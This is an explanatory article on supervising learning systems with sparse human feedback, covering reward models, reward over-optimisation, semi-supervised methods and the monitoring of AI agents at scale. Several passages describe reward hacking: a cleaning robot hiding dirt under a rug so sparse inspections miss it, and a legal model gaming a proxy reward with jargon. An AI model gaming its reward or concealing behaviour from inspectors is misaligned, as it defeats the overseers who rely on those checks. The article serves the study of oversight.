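# Overseeing learning systems with sparse human feedback and selective questions

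## Why human judgement is scarce, and how the problem is set up

Many machine-learning systems learn from human judgement. People rate a chatbot's answers, correct a program's classifications or tell a robot whether it did a job well, and a training procedure uses these judgements to improve the system's behaviour. But human judgement is slow and expensive to collect, and software produces far more behaviour than people can review. Researchers have therefore developed methods for training and supervising a system when people judge only a small fraction of what it does. In AI safety this work is usually called "scalable oversight", meaning supervision that keeps working as the volume of machine activity grows. The practical question is how small the judged fraction can become before the supervision stops preventing harm.

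AI agents already make more decisions than people can review. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic screens every action before it takes effect, and that month the screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Spending ten seconds on each decision would take about 2.8 million hours, the full working time of about 17,000 people for the month. Software therefore has to do nearly all of the checking, and Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* describes monitoring systems that flag potentially problematic activity for human review. The blocked decisions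 alone come to more than 21,000 a month. That count doesn't show how many harmful decisions the screening let through, and to learn that, someone would have to examine a sample of the decisions that passed.

Figures for Anthropic's staff also suggest that time for human review is scarce. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), summarised an internal Anthropic study from October. By August, the agents that employees were steering interactively ran for six times as long as the employees worked with them. Running time includes computation and tool use, which may not be useful work. Anthropic also estimated that in some teams, reading everything these sessions produced could take more than half the working week, and employees named checking as one of the main limits on using more agents. Rai, in *Anthropic's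 internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If engineers shared the reading of all new code equally, each would have more than 45 times as much to read.

All of these numbers come from Anthropic, which builds coding agents and so is presumably close to the extreme. Whether human review can keep up elsewhere is an open empirical question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking this, because the existing data consist mostly of capability benchmarks, which may not show whether oversight keeps pace.

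### Two difficulties with one name

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts machine learning accidents by where the design goes wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, or may have the right one but still get a system that acts badly because its training data were too few or poorly chosen. The paper's term "scalable oversight" covers a case between these, in which the designer knows the right objective, or could find it by consulting a person about each situation, but doing so often is impractical. The harm then comes from bad extrapolation from a few samples.

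The running example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone. Asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything would check its behaviour, but nobody will put up with being asked about every item. Ideally, the robot's objective would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. During training, however, the designer has time only for something like a glance at the floor for visible dirt.

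Researchers now also use "scalable oversight" for the different problem of supervising work that a person cannot judge correctly even with plenty of time. For example, a long proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics may be beyond every available reviewer. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether an unlimited supply of competent, patient reviewers would solve them. It would solve the robot designers' problem, because someone could inspect every cleaned office for hours, but the reviewers still could not judge the proof.

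The subject here is the quantity of human judgement, and the difficulty of judging is discussed only where it limits what sparse feedback can achieve. The two are related because a reviewer's verdict may be reliable after three hours with a piece of work but close to worthless after three minutes. An overseer who spreads a fixed number of hours over more and more cases will therefore eventually collect bad judgements.

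### Labels, policies and regret

A *label* is a human judgement of one case, such as a score for an answer, the correct diagnosis for an X-ray, or a preference between two summaries. *Labelled data* are cases with a label, and *unlabelled data* are cases the system has met or produced that nobody has judged. In ordinary supervised learning, a program fits a rule to labelled examples and applies it to new ones. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones.

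*Reinforcement learning* is trial and error with a score. An agent observes the state of its environment, such as the layout of a room or the text of a conversation so far. It takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its *policy*, usually written π. Experience comes in *episodes*, each a complete attempt at the task, like one game or one cleaned office. Over many episodes the training algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the expected total reward,

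$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T]$,

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. In a video game a program computes the reward at no cost. When the reward is a person's verdict on the result, every reward is a label and somebody has to supply it.

Supervised training usually finishes before the system goes to work. *Online learning* removes that separation: cases arrive one after another, the learner has to act on each, and what it learns from case 500 can help it only from case 501 onwards. Mistakes made along the way therefore count. Theorists add them up as *regret*, the gap between the total reward of some comparison policy and the total reward of the learner:

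$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\text{comparison}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\text{learner})$,

where $T$ is now the number of rounds. The comparison is often the best fixed policy in hindsight, and in some models it is a human expert.

Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, the comparison policy would have earned 9,500 over 10,000 rounds, and the learner earned 9,400. The regret is 100, or 0.01 per round. Typical theorems bound regret by a constant multiple of √T, where T is the number of rounds. If regret is exactly √T, it reaches 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps falling as T grows.

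That sounds reassuring largely because of the assumption that no round can add more than 1 to the regret, which rules out a single decision that ruins everything. Regret is also a sum, so a value of 100 could mean 10,000 shortfalls of 0.01 each, or 100 complete failures and 9,900 perfect rounds.

### Why labels do not keep

In image recognition, the shortage more or less eases as labels accumulate, because a photograph correctly labelled "cat" stays correctly labelled for every classifier trained later. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, argues in his essay *Efficient feedback* that two common situations break this pattern. In the first, people want a system whose decisions they would rate highly, but the range of possible outputs is so wide that a rating of one system's output is little help in judging another's. In the second, a system interacts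 with its surroundings, so different algorithms bring about different situations, and each algorithm needs labels for the situations it brings about.

Christiano's example is a system that answers questions. Its trainers could collect a database of questions with human-written answers and reuse it indefinitely, but training on it gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the recorded one. It also pushes the system to answer as a human would, even where it could do better by answering differently, for example by admitting that it doesn't know a common-sense fact instead of guessing. Once the system holds whole conversations, the database no longer resembles the conversations it has in practice, because users react to its particular errors in ways they seldom need to with other people.

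Scoring the system's own answers avoids these faults, but the labels go out of date. As training changes the system's answers, the old scores no longer cover them, so the trainers need fresh judgements throughout the training of each model. Christiano calls this a particularly hard constraint for work on controlling AI, because he thinks training methods with more human interaction tend to be safer. If interaction costs too much, developers will drift towards methods with less of it.

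He lists three ways to reduce the need for human ratings: train an evaluator to predict them, direct human effort to the most informative cases, and combine the ratings with other available data. The second and third were already standard research topics, but classical work on active and semi-supervised learning assumes that labels of every kind are scarce. In his setting, ordinary labelled data may be abundant, while feedback on the current behaviour of the system in training is scarce.

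### Reinforcement learning with most of the rewards hidden

Christiano framed this shortage as a research problem in a May 2016 essay on *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, and Amodei and colleagues drew heavily on the essay for their own account a month later. The set-up is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or time steps. Its performance still depends on the reward from all of them, so an agent that cleans well only when someone scores it performs badly, even if its visible scores are high.

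The problem changes considerably depending on how the rewards the agent sees are chosen. In the random version, the agent sees rewards for a random selection of episodes. In the active version, which Amodei and colleagues considered more interesting, the agent requests the reward for the episodes or steps where it would learn most, and tries to keep both the number of requests and the total training time low. There can also be versions in between. In practice, the visible rewards may be concentrated in certain places, such as a laboratory where a supervisor is present. The labelled episodes then differ systematically from the ones the agent must handle unobserved.

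Any proposed method should beat a simple baseline that discards the unlabelled episodes and runs an ordinary algorithm on the rest. With rewards on a random tenth of episodes, this baseline needs ten times as many episodes to collect the same number of labels, so it learns very slowly. It also saves no human labour, because it needs as many labels as a fully supervised agent. A useful method must learn from the unlabelled episodes too. It might use them to learn how the environment responds to actions, or use the labelled episodes to find a proxy, an easily obtained signal that predicts the human judgement. The aim is to learn almost as quickly and as robustly as if someone had labelled every episode.

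Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with basic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart or swinging up a pendulum. The experiment would reveal the reward on a random 10% of episodes and test whether the agent still learned nearly as fast as with full rewards. They expected it would, because the rewards in these tasks have a very simple structure. Atari games would come next, where an agent might work out the scoring rules by requesting the reward for a few frames in which enemy ships blow up. Later tasks, such as robot locomotion, would have much more complex rewards, which a human could supply directly if the agent needed few enough of them.

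The pole and pendulum tasks are a fair test of whether an algorithm can use unlabelled experience at all, but they test oversight only weakly. A short formula captures the whole reward, and a pole that falls over during an unlabelled episode does no damage.

### The price of a judgement

To compare methods, one needs a single scale for machine effort and human effort. Christiano's essay offers a simple cost measure, N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes the agent runs and F is the number on which it receives feedback. A judgement thus costs as much as a thousand episodes. For an agent that runs 10,000 episodes the measure gives these totals:

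| Share of episodes judged | Judgements (F) | Total cost | Part spent on judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,010,000 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,010,000 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 110,000 | 90.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 20,000 | 50.0% |

If a judgement costs 1,000 times as much as an episode, judging 1% of episodes instead of all of them cuts the total cost by a factor of 91. The next tenfold reduction in labels cuts it by a factor of only 5.5. In general, if a judgement costs k times as much as an episode, the episodes become the larger expense once people judge fewer than one in k. The ratio of 1,000 is only illustrative. It would be lower for a slow physical robot, because its episodes are expensive, and could be far higher for long software tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the model Claude Mythos Preview could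 manage tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A careful review of one such result might take hours.

The measure also shows how much extra practice a developer could accept in exchange for fewer labels. At a judging rate of 1%, each episode costs 11 units on average, so an agent could run 910,000 episodes for the same total cost as 10,000 fully judged ones. At that rate, a method that needs fifty times as much experience would still cost less than judging every episode.

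But 900,900 of those 910,000 episodes would take place with nobody judging them, and the formula charges one unit for each, whatever happened in it. Take two agents that both run 10,000 episodes with 100 judged and end up with equally good policies. During training, one of them left some dust in the corners. The other put a wet mop into an electrical socket and burned the office down. Both cost 110,000. In a simulator this is harmless, because the only thing an episode uses up is computing time. For an agent at work in the world, the bill needs another term:

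$N + 1000F + \sum_i h_i$,

where $h_i$ is the harm done in episode $i$, in the same units. Going from full judging to 1% saves 9,900,000 units. If that step lets through a single accident worth more than this, and full judging would have prevented it, the saving was a loss.

The new term is hard to use because nobody has measured the harm in unjudged episodes. Judging more episodes helps only in part, because a verdict that comes after the harm can improve the next episode but can't undo what happened. To prevent harm, a person has to check an action before the agent takes it. Amodei and colleagues noted that this runs into the same shortage of human judgement, because an agent that is still exploring may take too many risky actions for people to check, or take them too fast for people to judge. Checking in advance can work only if the agent can judge well which actions need human review.

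## Training a model to predict human judgement

When human labels are scarce, researchers can train a second model on them to predict the judgements people don't have time to make. This *reward model* gives the agent a reward on every episode, even though people judge only a few. Christiano suggested an early version in *Efficient feedback*, an evaluator that he wanted to train in parallel with the system it evaluates. He called the approach straightforward in some sense but suspected that getting it to work well would be hard.

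The usual version is a loop:

1. The agent acts and produces a batch of outputs, such as answers to questions or clips of robot movement.
2. A person looks at a few pairs of outputs and picks the better one in each.
3. A training procedure fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the agent's policy to raise the predicted reward.
5. The changed agent produces new outputs, and the person compares some of those.

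The last step is needed because labels go out of date as the agent changes. People compare pairs rather than give scores because their comparisons tend to be more consistent. Christiano also argued that trainers will want to judge a system more strictly as it improves, which would require constant adjustments to a model of absolute scores but not to a model of comparisons.

### From comparisons to a score

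The reward model gives each output a number, $r$, and a formula turns two such numbers into a predicted choice. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It puts the probability that a person prefers output $a$ to output $b$ at

$P(a \succ b) = \dfrac{1}{1 + \exp(r(b) - r(a))}$.

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as $a$'s lead grows. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the loss

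$L(r) = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$,

where the sum runs over all comparisons.

Suppose the model gives $a$ a score of 2 and $b$ a score of 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers $a$ is then $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If the person chooses $a$, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If they choose $b$, it adds 1.31. Training widens the gap between the two scores if the person chose $a$ and narrows it if they chose $b$. The adjustment is larger when the predicted probability of the actual choice was lower.

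A single mistaken answer can add a lot to the loss. If the model scores $a$ ten points above $b$ and the person picks $b$ by mistake, that comparison adds 10. A common fix is to assume that people answer at random some of the time. If the assumed rate is 10%, the model never gives either choice a probability below 5%, so no single comparison can add more than about 3.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons can therefore identify only relative rewards. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. If both outputs in a pair are dangerous, the person picks the less dangerous one, and the data doesn't record that both were unacceptable. A developer who wants the agent to stop below some minimum standard needs another kind of label to define that standard.

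### Robots and Atari games in 2017

By 2017, researchers had long used human ratings to train reinforcement learning systems, but mostly on simple tasks. That year, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this method to the much larger neural networks then in use. They hid the true reward from the agent on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, called a tie, or declared the pair impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Each experiment took 30 minutes to five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

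| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, and better than the true reward on one |
| Simulated one-legged robot doing backflips | 900, in under an hour | Flipped, landed upright and repeated |
| Simulated two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned the behaviour |
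| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes of scenery confused it |

The last three rows are the most relevant to oversight, because no program existed to compute a reward for those behaviours. The researchers supplied the comparisons for these rows, so the judges knew exactly how the system worked.

On the robotics tasks, a human comparison was 50% to 100% as useful as one generated from the true reward. With 1,400 computer-generated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents given the true reward. The researchers guessed that the learned reward is also higher for behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes it easier to learn from. Similarly, in the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the comparable agent trained on the true score. Random exploration seldom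 gets a car past another in that game, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so that the labels became stale, the agents sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Presumably the early clips gave the reward model little evidence about how a competent player wins a point. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during training.

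The researchers estimate that a learned reward model cut the number of interactions people must judge by roughly a factor of 1,000. All these experiments ran in simulators, so they measured only the saving in labour.

### Reward models for language models

Developers now train chatbots with much the same loop, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In the standard sequence, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a language model first learns to imitate good answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question. In one pair from a public dataset, the question is who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. Much of the method's appeal is that choosing between two answers takes far less work than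 writing an ideal one.

The reward model is usually a language model too. Its designers remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach one that outputs a single number. The final stage trains the chatbot to maximise

$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$,

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the chatbot before this stage. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability the new chatbot gives to its own answers and the probability the old one gave them. The number $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving away from the old chatbot, because a chatbot that moves far may find answers that the reward model overrates. Some newer methods, such as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), train the chatbot on the comparisons directly and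 skip the separate reward model.

Language models can now make some of the comparisons that people used to make. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses it to produce the preference data. Other developers give an AI grader a *rubric*, a written scoring guide, or train a small grader to copy the judgements of a stronger model. In mathematics and programming, a program can sometimes check the answer or run the code, so no judgement is needed.

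An AI-written "label" is a prediction of what a person would have said. It takes almost no human time, but its accuracy depends on the grader. Random human errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, but if a grader always prefers longer answers, collecting more of its labels only repeats that bias. People still have to write the principles and check a sample of the grader's verdicts against their own, so some of the labour has moved from labelling to these tasks.

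### Cheap signals as evidence

A reward model is one kind of proxy, and an agent can use several at once. For the office-cleaning robot, the judgement that matters is a detailed inspection that takes hours. The user can answer "is the room clean?" in seconds, and the answer usually matches the inspection. Checking for visible dirt with a camera takes almost no effort, and the result usually matches the user's answer. The robot could use a few inspections to learn how far to trust the user's answers, and many of those answers to learn how far to trust the camera. It could then do most of its practice with the camera alone.

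Christiano calls this "semi-supervised learning from side information". The learner sees an easy-to-obtain signal $s$ in every episode and a harder-to-obtain judgement $y$ in a few. It learns to predict $y$ from $s$ and its other observations, and tries to make the predicted $y$ high rather than $s$ itself. A robot trying to leave no visible dirt on the floor gains by sweeping dirt under the rug. This doesn't help if the robot is trying to get a good inspection, because once it has hidden the dirt, a spotless floor is no longer evidence of a clean room. The researchers who proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning in 2016 therefore hoped it would reward openness. An agent that depends on easy-to-obtain feedback to learn what an inspection would find has reason to keep that feedback reliable.

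A made-up example shows when this works. Suppose a room scores 1 if it passes inspection and 0 if it fails, and 90% of rooms with spotless floors have passed. We subtract 0.2 for the robot's time and energy if it cleans properly, and 0.05 if it hides the dirt under the rug. If the predictor has information only about the floor, it predicts 0.9 either way, so hiding the dirt is worth 0.85 and cleaning is worth 0.70. If it also has information about what the robot did, and has learned that rooms with dirt under the rug fail, hiding the dirt is worth −0.05.

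The robot's motive to cheat disappears only if the predictor has access to what the robot did, the inspector looks under rugs, and some of the inspected rooms had dirt under them. Sparse labels make it hard to ensure that inspectors see such rooms. If the robot hides dirt in 100 of 10,000 episodes and people inspect a random 1%, they should expect to find one case, and there is a 37% chance that they find none. If they find none, the predictor has to estimate how inspectors would rate these rooms. If its estimate is too high, training makes hiding more common until inspections catch it, which is too late to prevent any lasting harm.

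The reward models that train chatbots are often like the predictor that sees only the floor. They are given the finished answer and may have no way to check whether a cited source exists or whether the stated reasoning produced the conclusion.

### When the reward model stops being a good guide

Training an agent against a reward model is a search for outputs with high predicted scores. The search finds both good outputs and ones that the model overrates. Early in training, the good outputs dominate and true quality rises. Past some point, true quality falls while the predicted score keeps rising. This is called *over-optimisation*, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

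Measuring the effect would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

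They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and these curves fitted the gold score:

$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$ and $R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$.

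$\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ gives the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ the strength of over-optimisation. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000.

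Random errors in the reward model can't fully explain this. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An output whose proxy score is two points above average would then be only one point above average in true quality, on average, but more selection would still always improve true quality. The gold scores fell, so either the errors didn't behave like this noise or the search was finding outputs where the proxy was more systematically wrong.

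With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times didn't. Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle earlier, like stopping a run sooner, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

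A developer would like to stop at the peak but can't locate it from the proxy's score, which keeps rising after the peak has passed. Finding the peak requires new judgements from whoever the proxy imitates.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted DPO and similar methods well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

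### What more labels buy

The 2022 experiments left open exactly how the damage depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. In their model, the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$,

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, allowing the system to move further adds nothing and risks over-optimisation, so the allowance should grow only with the logarithm of the data.

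They tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. In the main test, it explained 99.2% of the variation in the best score reached. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the general shape. Taken at face value, the formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The trend also held in a test with noisy labels, where about a third of the recorded preferences differed from the noiseless ones.

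Most of the average improvement comes early, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use fewer labels. But the theory assumes that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution, in which outcomes vastly worse than average almost never occur. It therefore gives no reason to think that rare disasters also decline with so few labels. Aouad and colleagues leave other distributions, real human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

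*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the gap between proxy and true reward depends on how weak the KL penalty is and on the proxy's mean squared error. The derivation assumes that proxies are right on average, so it doesn't cover a proxy with a systematic bias, such as one that has learned a mistake its human raters share.

Training against a proxy reward can reduce a model's accuracy early in the run. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a model trained this way on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, on a larger set of 320 examples, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

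The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. If that is an average per token, as such logs often are, it isn't comparable with the distances in the 2022 experiments. Still, it is consistent with a warning from Gao and colleagues that a very small but well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour, so limiting KL does not reliably limit harm.

The common remedy is to collect new labels on the agent's current outputs and retrain the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds, but so did the gains in performance. Restarting each round from the original model was robust but limited what later rounds could achieve, while agents that started rounds in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

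### Asking the expert again

Ye and Benton built a training method around this problem, for work that an expert can judge well but only in small quantities, and that no program can check. The method trains a model against a proxy until true quality starts to fall, then pauses to collect new expert feedback and update the proxy before training resumes. The feedback includes a written critique and a score.

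They tried it on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write 1,000-word short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on an AI alignment research proposal, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each proxy grader started as a copy of the model in training. No human graded anything, because the stronger model stood in for a person, much as the gold model had in the earlier experiments.

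The researchers first trained each model directly on the expert's scores to set a ceiling, using on the order of 100,000 judgements. This raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and by 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of each gain the other methods recovered, and how many times fewer expert judgements they needed than direct training.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
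|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the expert's grading instructions and no updates | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with a rubric based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on smaller batches of critiques | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on larger batches of critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The top row shows how well AI grading works without any expert teaching, though the researchers still used expert checks to find its best point. The rubrics did no better than this on research plans. They helped with stories, but almost all the improvement came in the first round. The rubric run on stories used about 3,000 expert judgements. Writing a rubric took only ten examples, and most of the judgements went into choosing between candidate graders and checking every 50 training steps whether quality had begun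 to fall.

Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy's parameters, worked much better. The smallest version for stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 after every 500 steps. The largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000 after every 800. These versions updated the proxy on a fixed schedule, rather than when signs of over-optimisation appeared, because the fine-tuned proxies were generally more robust.

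The written critiques were essential. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the largest version, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. A proxy trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. If this carries over to people, asking an expert to explain a verdict may be a better use of their time than asking for many more verdicts.

Fresh feedback also mattered. The researchers took the proxies from successive rounds of the story experiment and trained a new model from scratch against each. Training against the second- or third-round proxy recovered the whole gain, but training against the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's output, so a test on that output would not have shown which were safe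 to train against.

Agreement between the proxy and the expert is also an unreliable guide during training. The correlation between them fell as training went on, and sometimes the expert's score dropped while the correlation was still positive. A formula for predicting changes in the expert's score from that relationship usually predicted improvement even when quality was falling. Measuring the correlation without much noise took about a thousand expert judgements. Over-optimisation was also hard to reverse.

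The exact savings are provisional because the study covers two tasks with one or two runs per method, and an AI expert is probably more consistent than a group of people. The method also still needs a lot of expert work. If 3,000 judgements were about 50 times fewer than the ceiling for stories, the ceiling took roughly 150,000, and 20 times fewer would be about 7,500. At twenty minutes per critique, those 7,500 would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Recovering the last fifth of the gain raised the total to about 50,000 judgements. Part of that increase may be avoidable, because the researchers attribute the shortfall of the smaller versions mainly to unstable training that better settings might fix.

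All these percentages describe average quality. A model that writes one disastrous research plan in a thousand would have almost the same average score as a model that writes none, and a routine check of 100 random plans would contain no disastrous plan about nine times in ten.

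## Learning from the cases nobody has judged

A reward model learns only from the cases that people have labelled, and most of an agent's behaviour goes unlabelled. Semi-supervised learning also uses the unlabelled behaviour, so the model learns more from the same number of human judgements.

Because nobody has judged the unlabelled cases, they can help a system learn only if the way cases are distributed is related to their correct labels. Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two usual assumptions. The *smoothness assumption* is that if two cases are close together in a crowded region, their labels should be close too. The *cluster assumption* is that cases of the same class lie near each other, with a sparsely populated gap between classes. If both hold, the system can extend one case's label to its whole group.

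### When a label can spread

Suppose the office-cleaning robot weighs everything it finds. Of 1,000 items, 500 are sweet wrappers weighing a gram or two and 500 are phones weighing 150 to 250 grams. A program can find these two groups from the weights alone. A person then labels one wrapper "throw away" and one phone "put aside", and the program copies each label to the rest of its group, so all 1,000 items are labelled correctly after two human judgements. Without the other 998 weights, the program would have had no good way to decide where to set the cutoff between 1 gram and 200 grams.

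Now suppose the robot finds 1,000 sheets of paper, of which 990 are scrap and ten are signed contracts. Every sheet weighs 5 grams, so the program finds a single group. A person labels one random sheet, which is almost certainly scrap, and the program copies "throw away" to all the others. The program labels 99% of the sheets correctly, but the robot throws away every contract. If the person labels 20 random sheets instead, there is still about an 82% chance that none of them is a contract. Another 100,000 unlabelled sheets wouldn't help, because they would also weigh 5 grams.

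### Pretraining

Weight was a poor basis for grouping paper. *Pretraining* is a way for a neural network to learn better features from unlabelled data. A language model learns to predict each word in a very large body of text from the words before it, by minimising

$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$,

where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$. The text supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. In the process the network develops internal representations that place passages with similar meanings near each other, even if they share few words. A developer then adds a small output layer and trains the model on a modest number of labels. Those labels don't have to teach it English. They only have to teach it which of the differences it already represents matter to the person judging.

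Pretraining on unlabelled data probably reduces the need for human labels more than any other method in current practice. It is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone starts counting labels. Reward models built from language models also benefit from it. *GRAM* (2025) extends the idea by training the reward model itself on unlabelled data, though on a much smaller scale than language model pretraining. Pretraining doesn't remove the need for labels, however. The reward models that Gao and colleagues tested were language models too, and they still did badly with few comparisons.

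### Pseudo-labels and consistency

Another approach uses the model's own predictions as extra labels, called *pseudo-labels*. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, applied it to reward models for simulated robots. They trained a reward model on comparisons, used it to predict the preferred clip in unlabelled pairs, and kept only the predictions with a probability above a threshold $c$. For one labelled and one unlabelled pair, the loss is

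$-\log P(\text{recorded choice}) - \lambda \, \mathbb{1}[P(\text{predicted choice}) > c] \, \log P(\text{predicted choice})$.

The factor $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels. Park and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $c$ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two scores must differ by at least 4.6 or 6.9, respectively, to meet these thresholds.

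A pseudo-label, which is the model's own prediction used as a label, can change the model very little if the model is already 99% confident in it. It adds at most 0.01 to the loss, while a human label on a pair that the model scores equally adds 0.69. Pseudo-labels become more useful when the model is trained to give the same answer for an altered version of the case, where it may be less confident. Park and colleagues therefore cropped each clip at random, kept the label, and trained on the shorter clips.

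This is a form of *consistency training*, which can also work with no labels at all. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, training minimises

$\sum_x \| p(x') - p(x'') \|^2$,

where $x'$ and $x''$ are two randomly altered copies of the same unlabelled case $x$, and $p$ gives the model's predicted probabilities. This term alone would be satisfied by a model that gives every case the same answer, so developers combine it with a loss on labelled cases.

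The method assumes that the alterations don't change the correct label, so choosing them is also a human judgement, and it affects every case. Cropping half a second from a clip of a walking robot is presumably harmless, unless the robot knocks over a cup in that half-second. In text, deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning. Li and colleagues faced a related problem with Atari agents that read the console's memory instead of the screen. They argue that the usual image alterations can distort such data so much that the smoothness and cluster assumptions fail, so they designed a different alteration.

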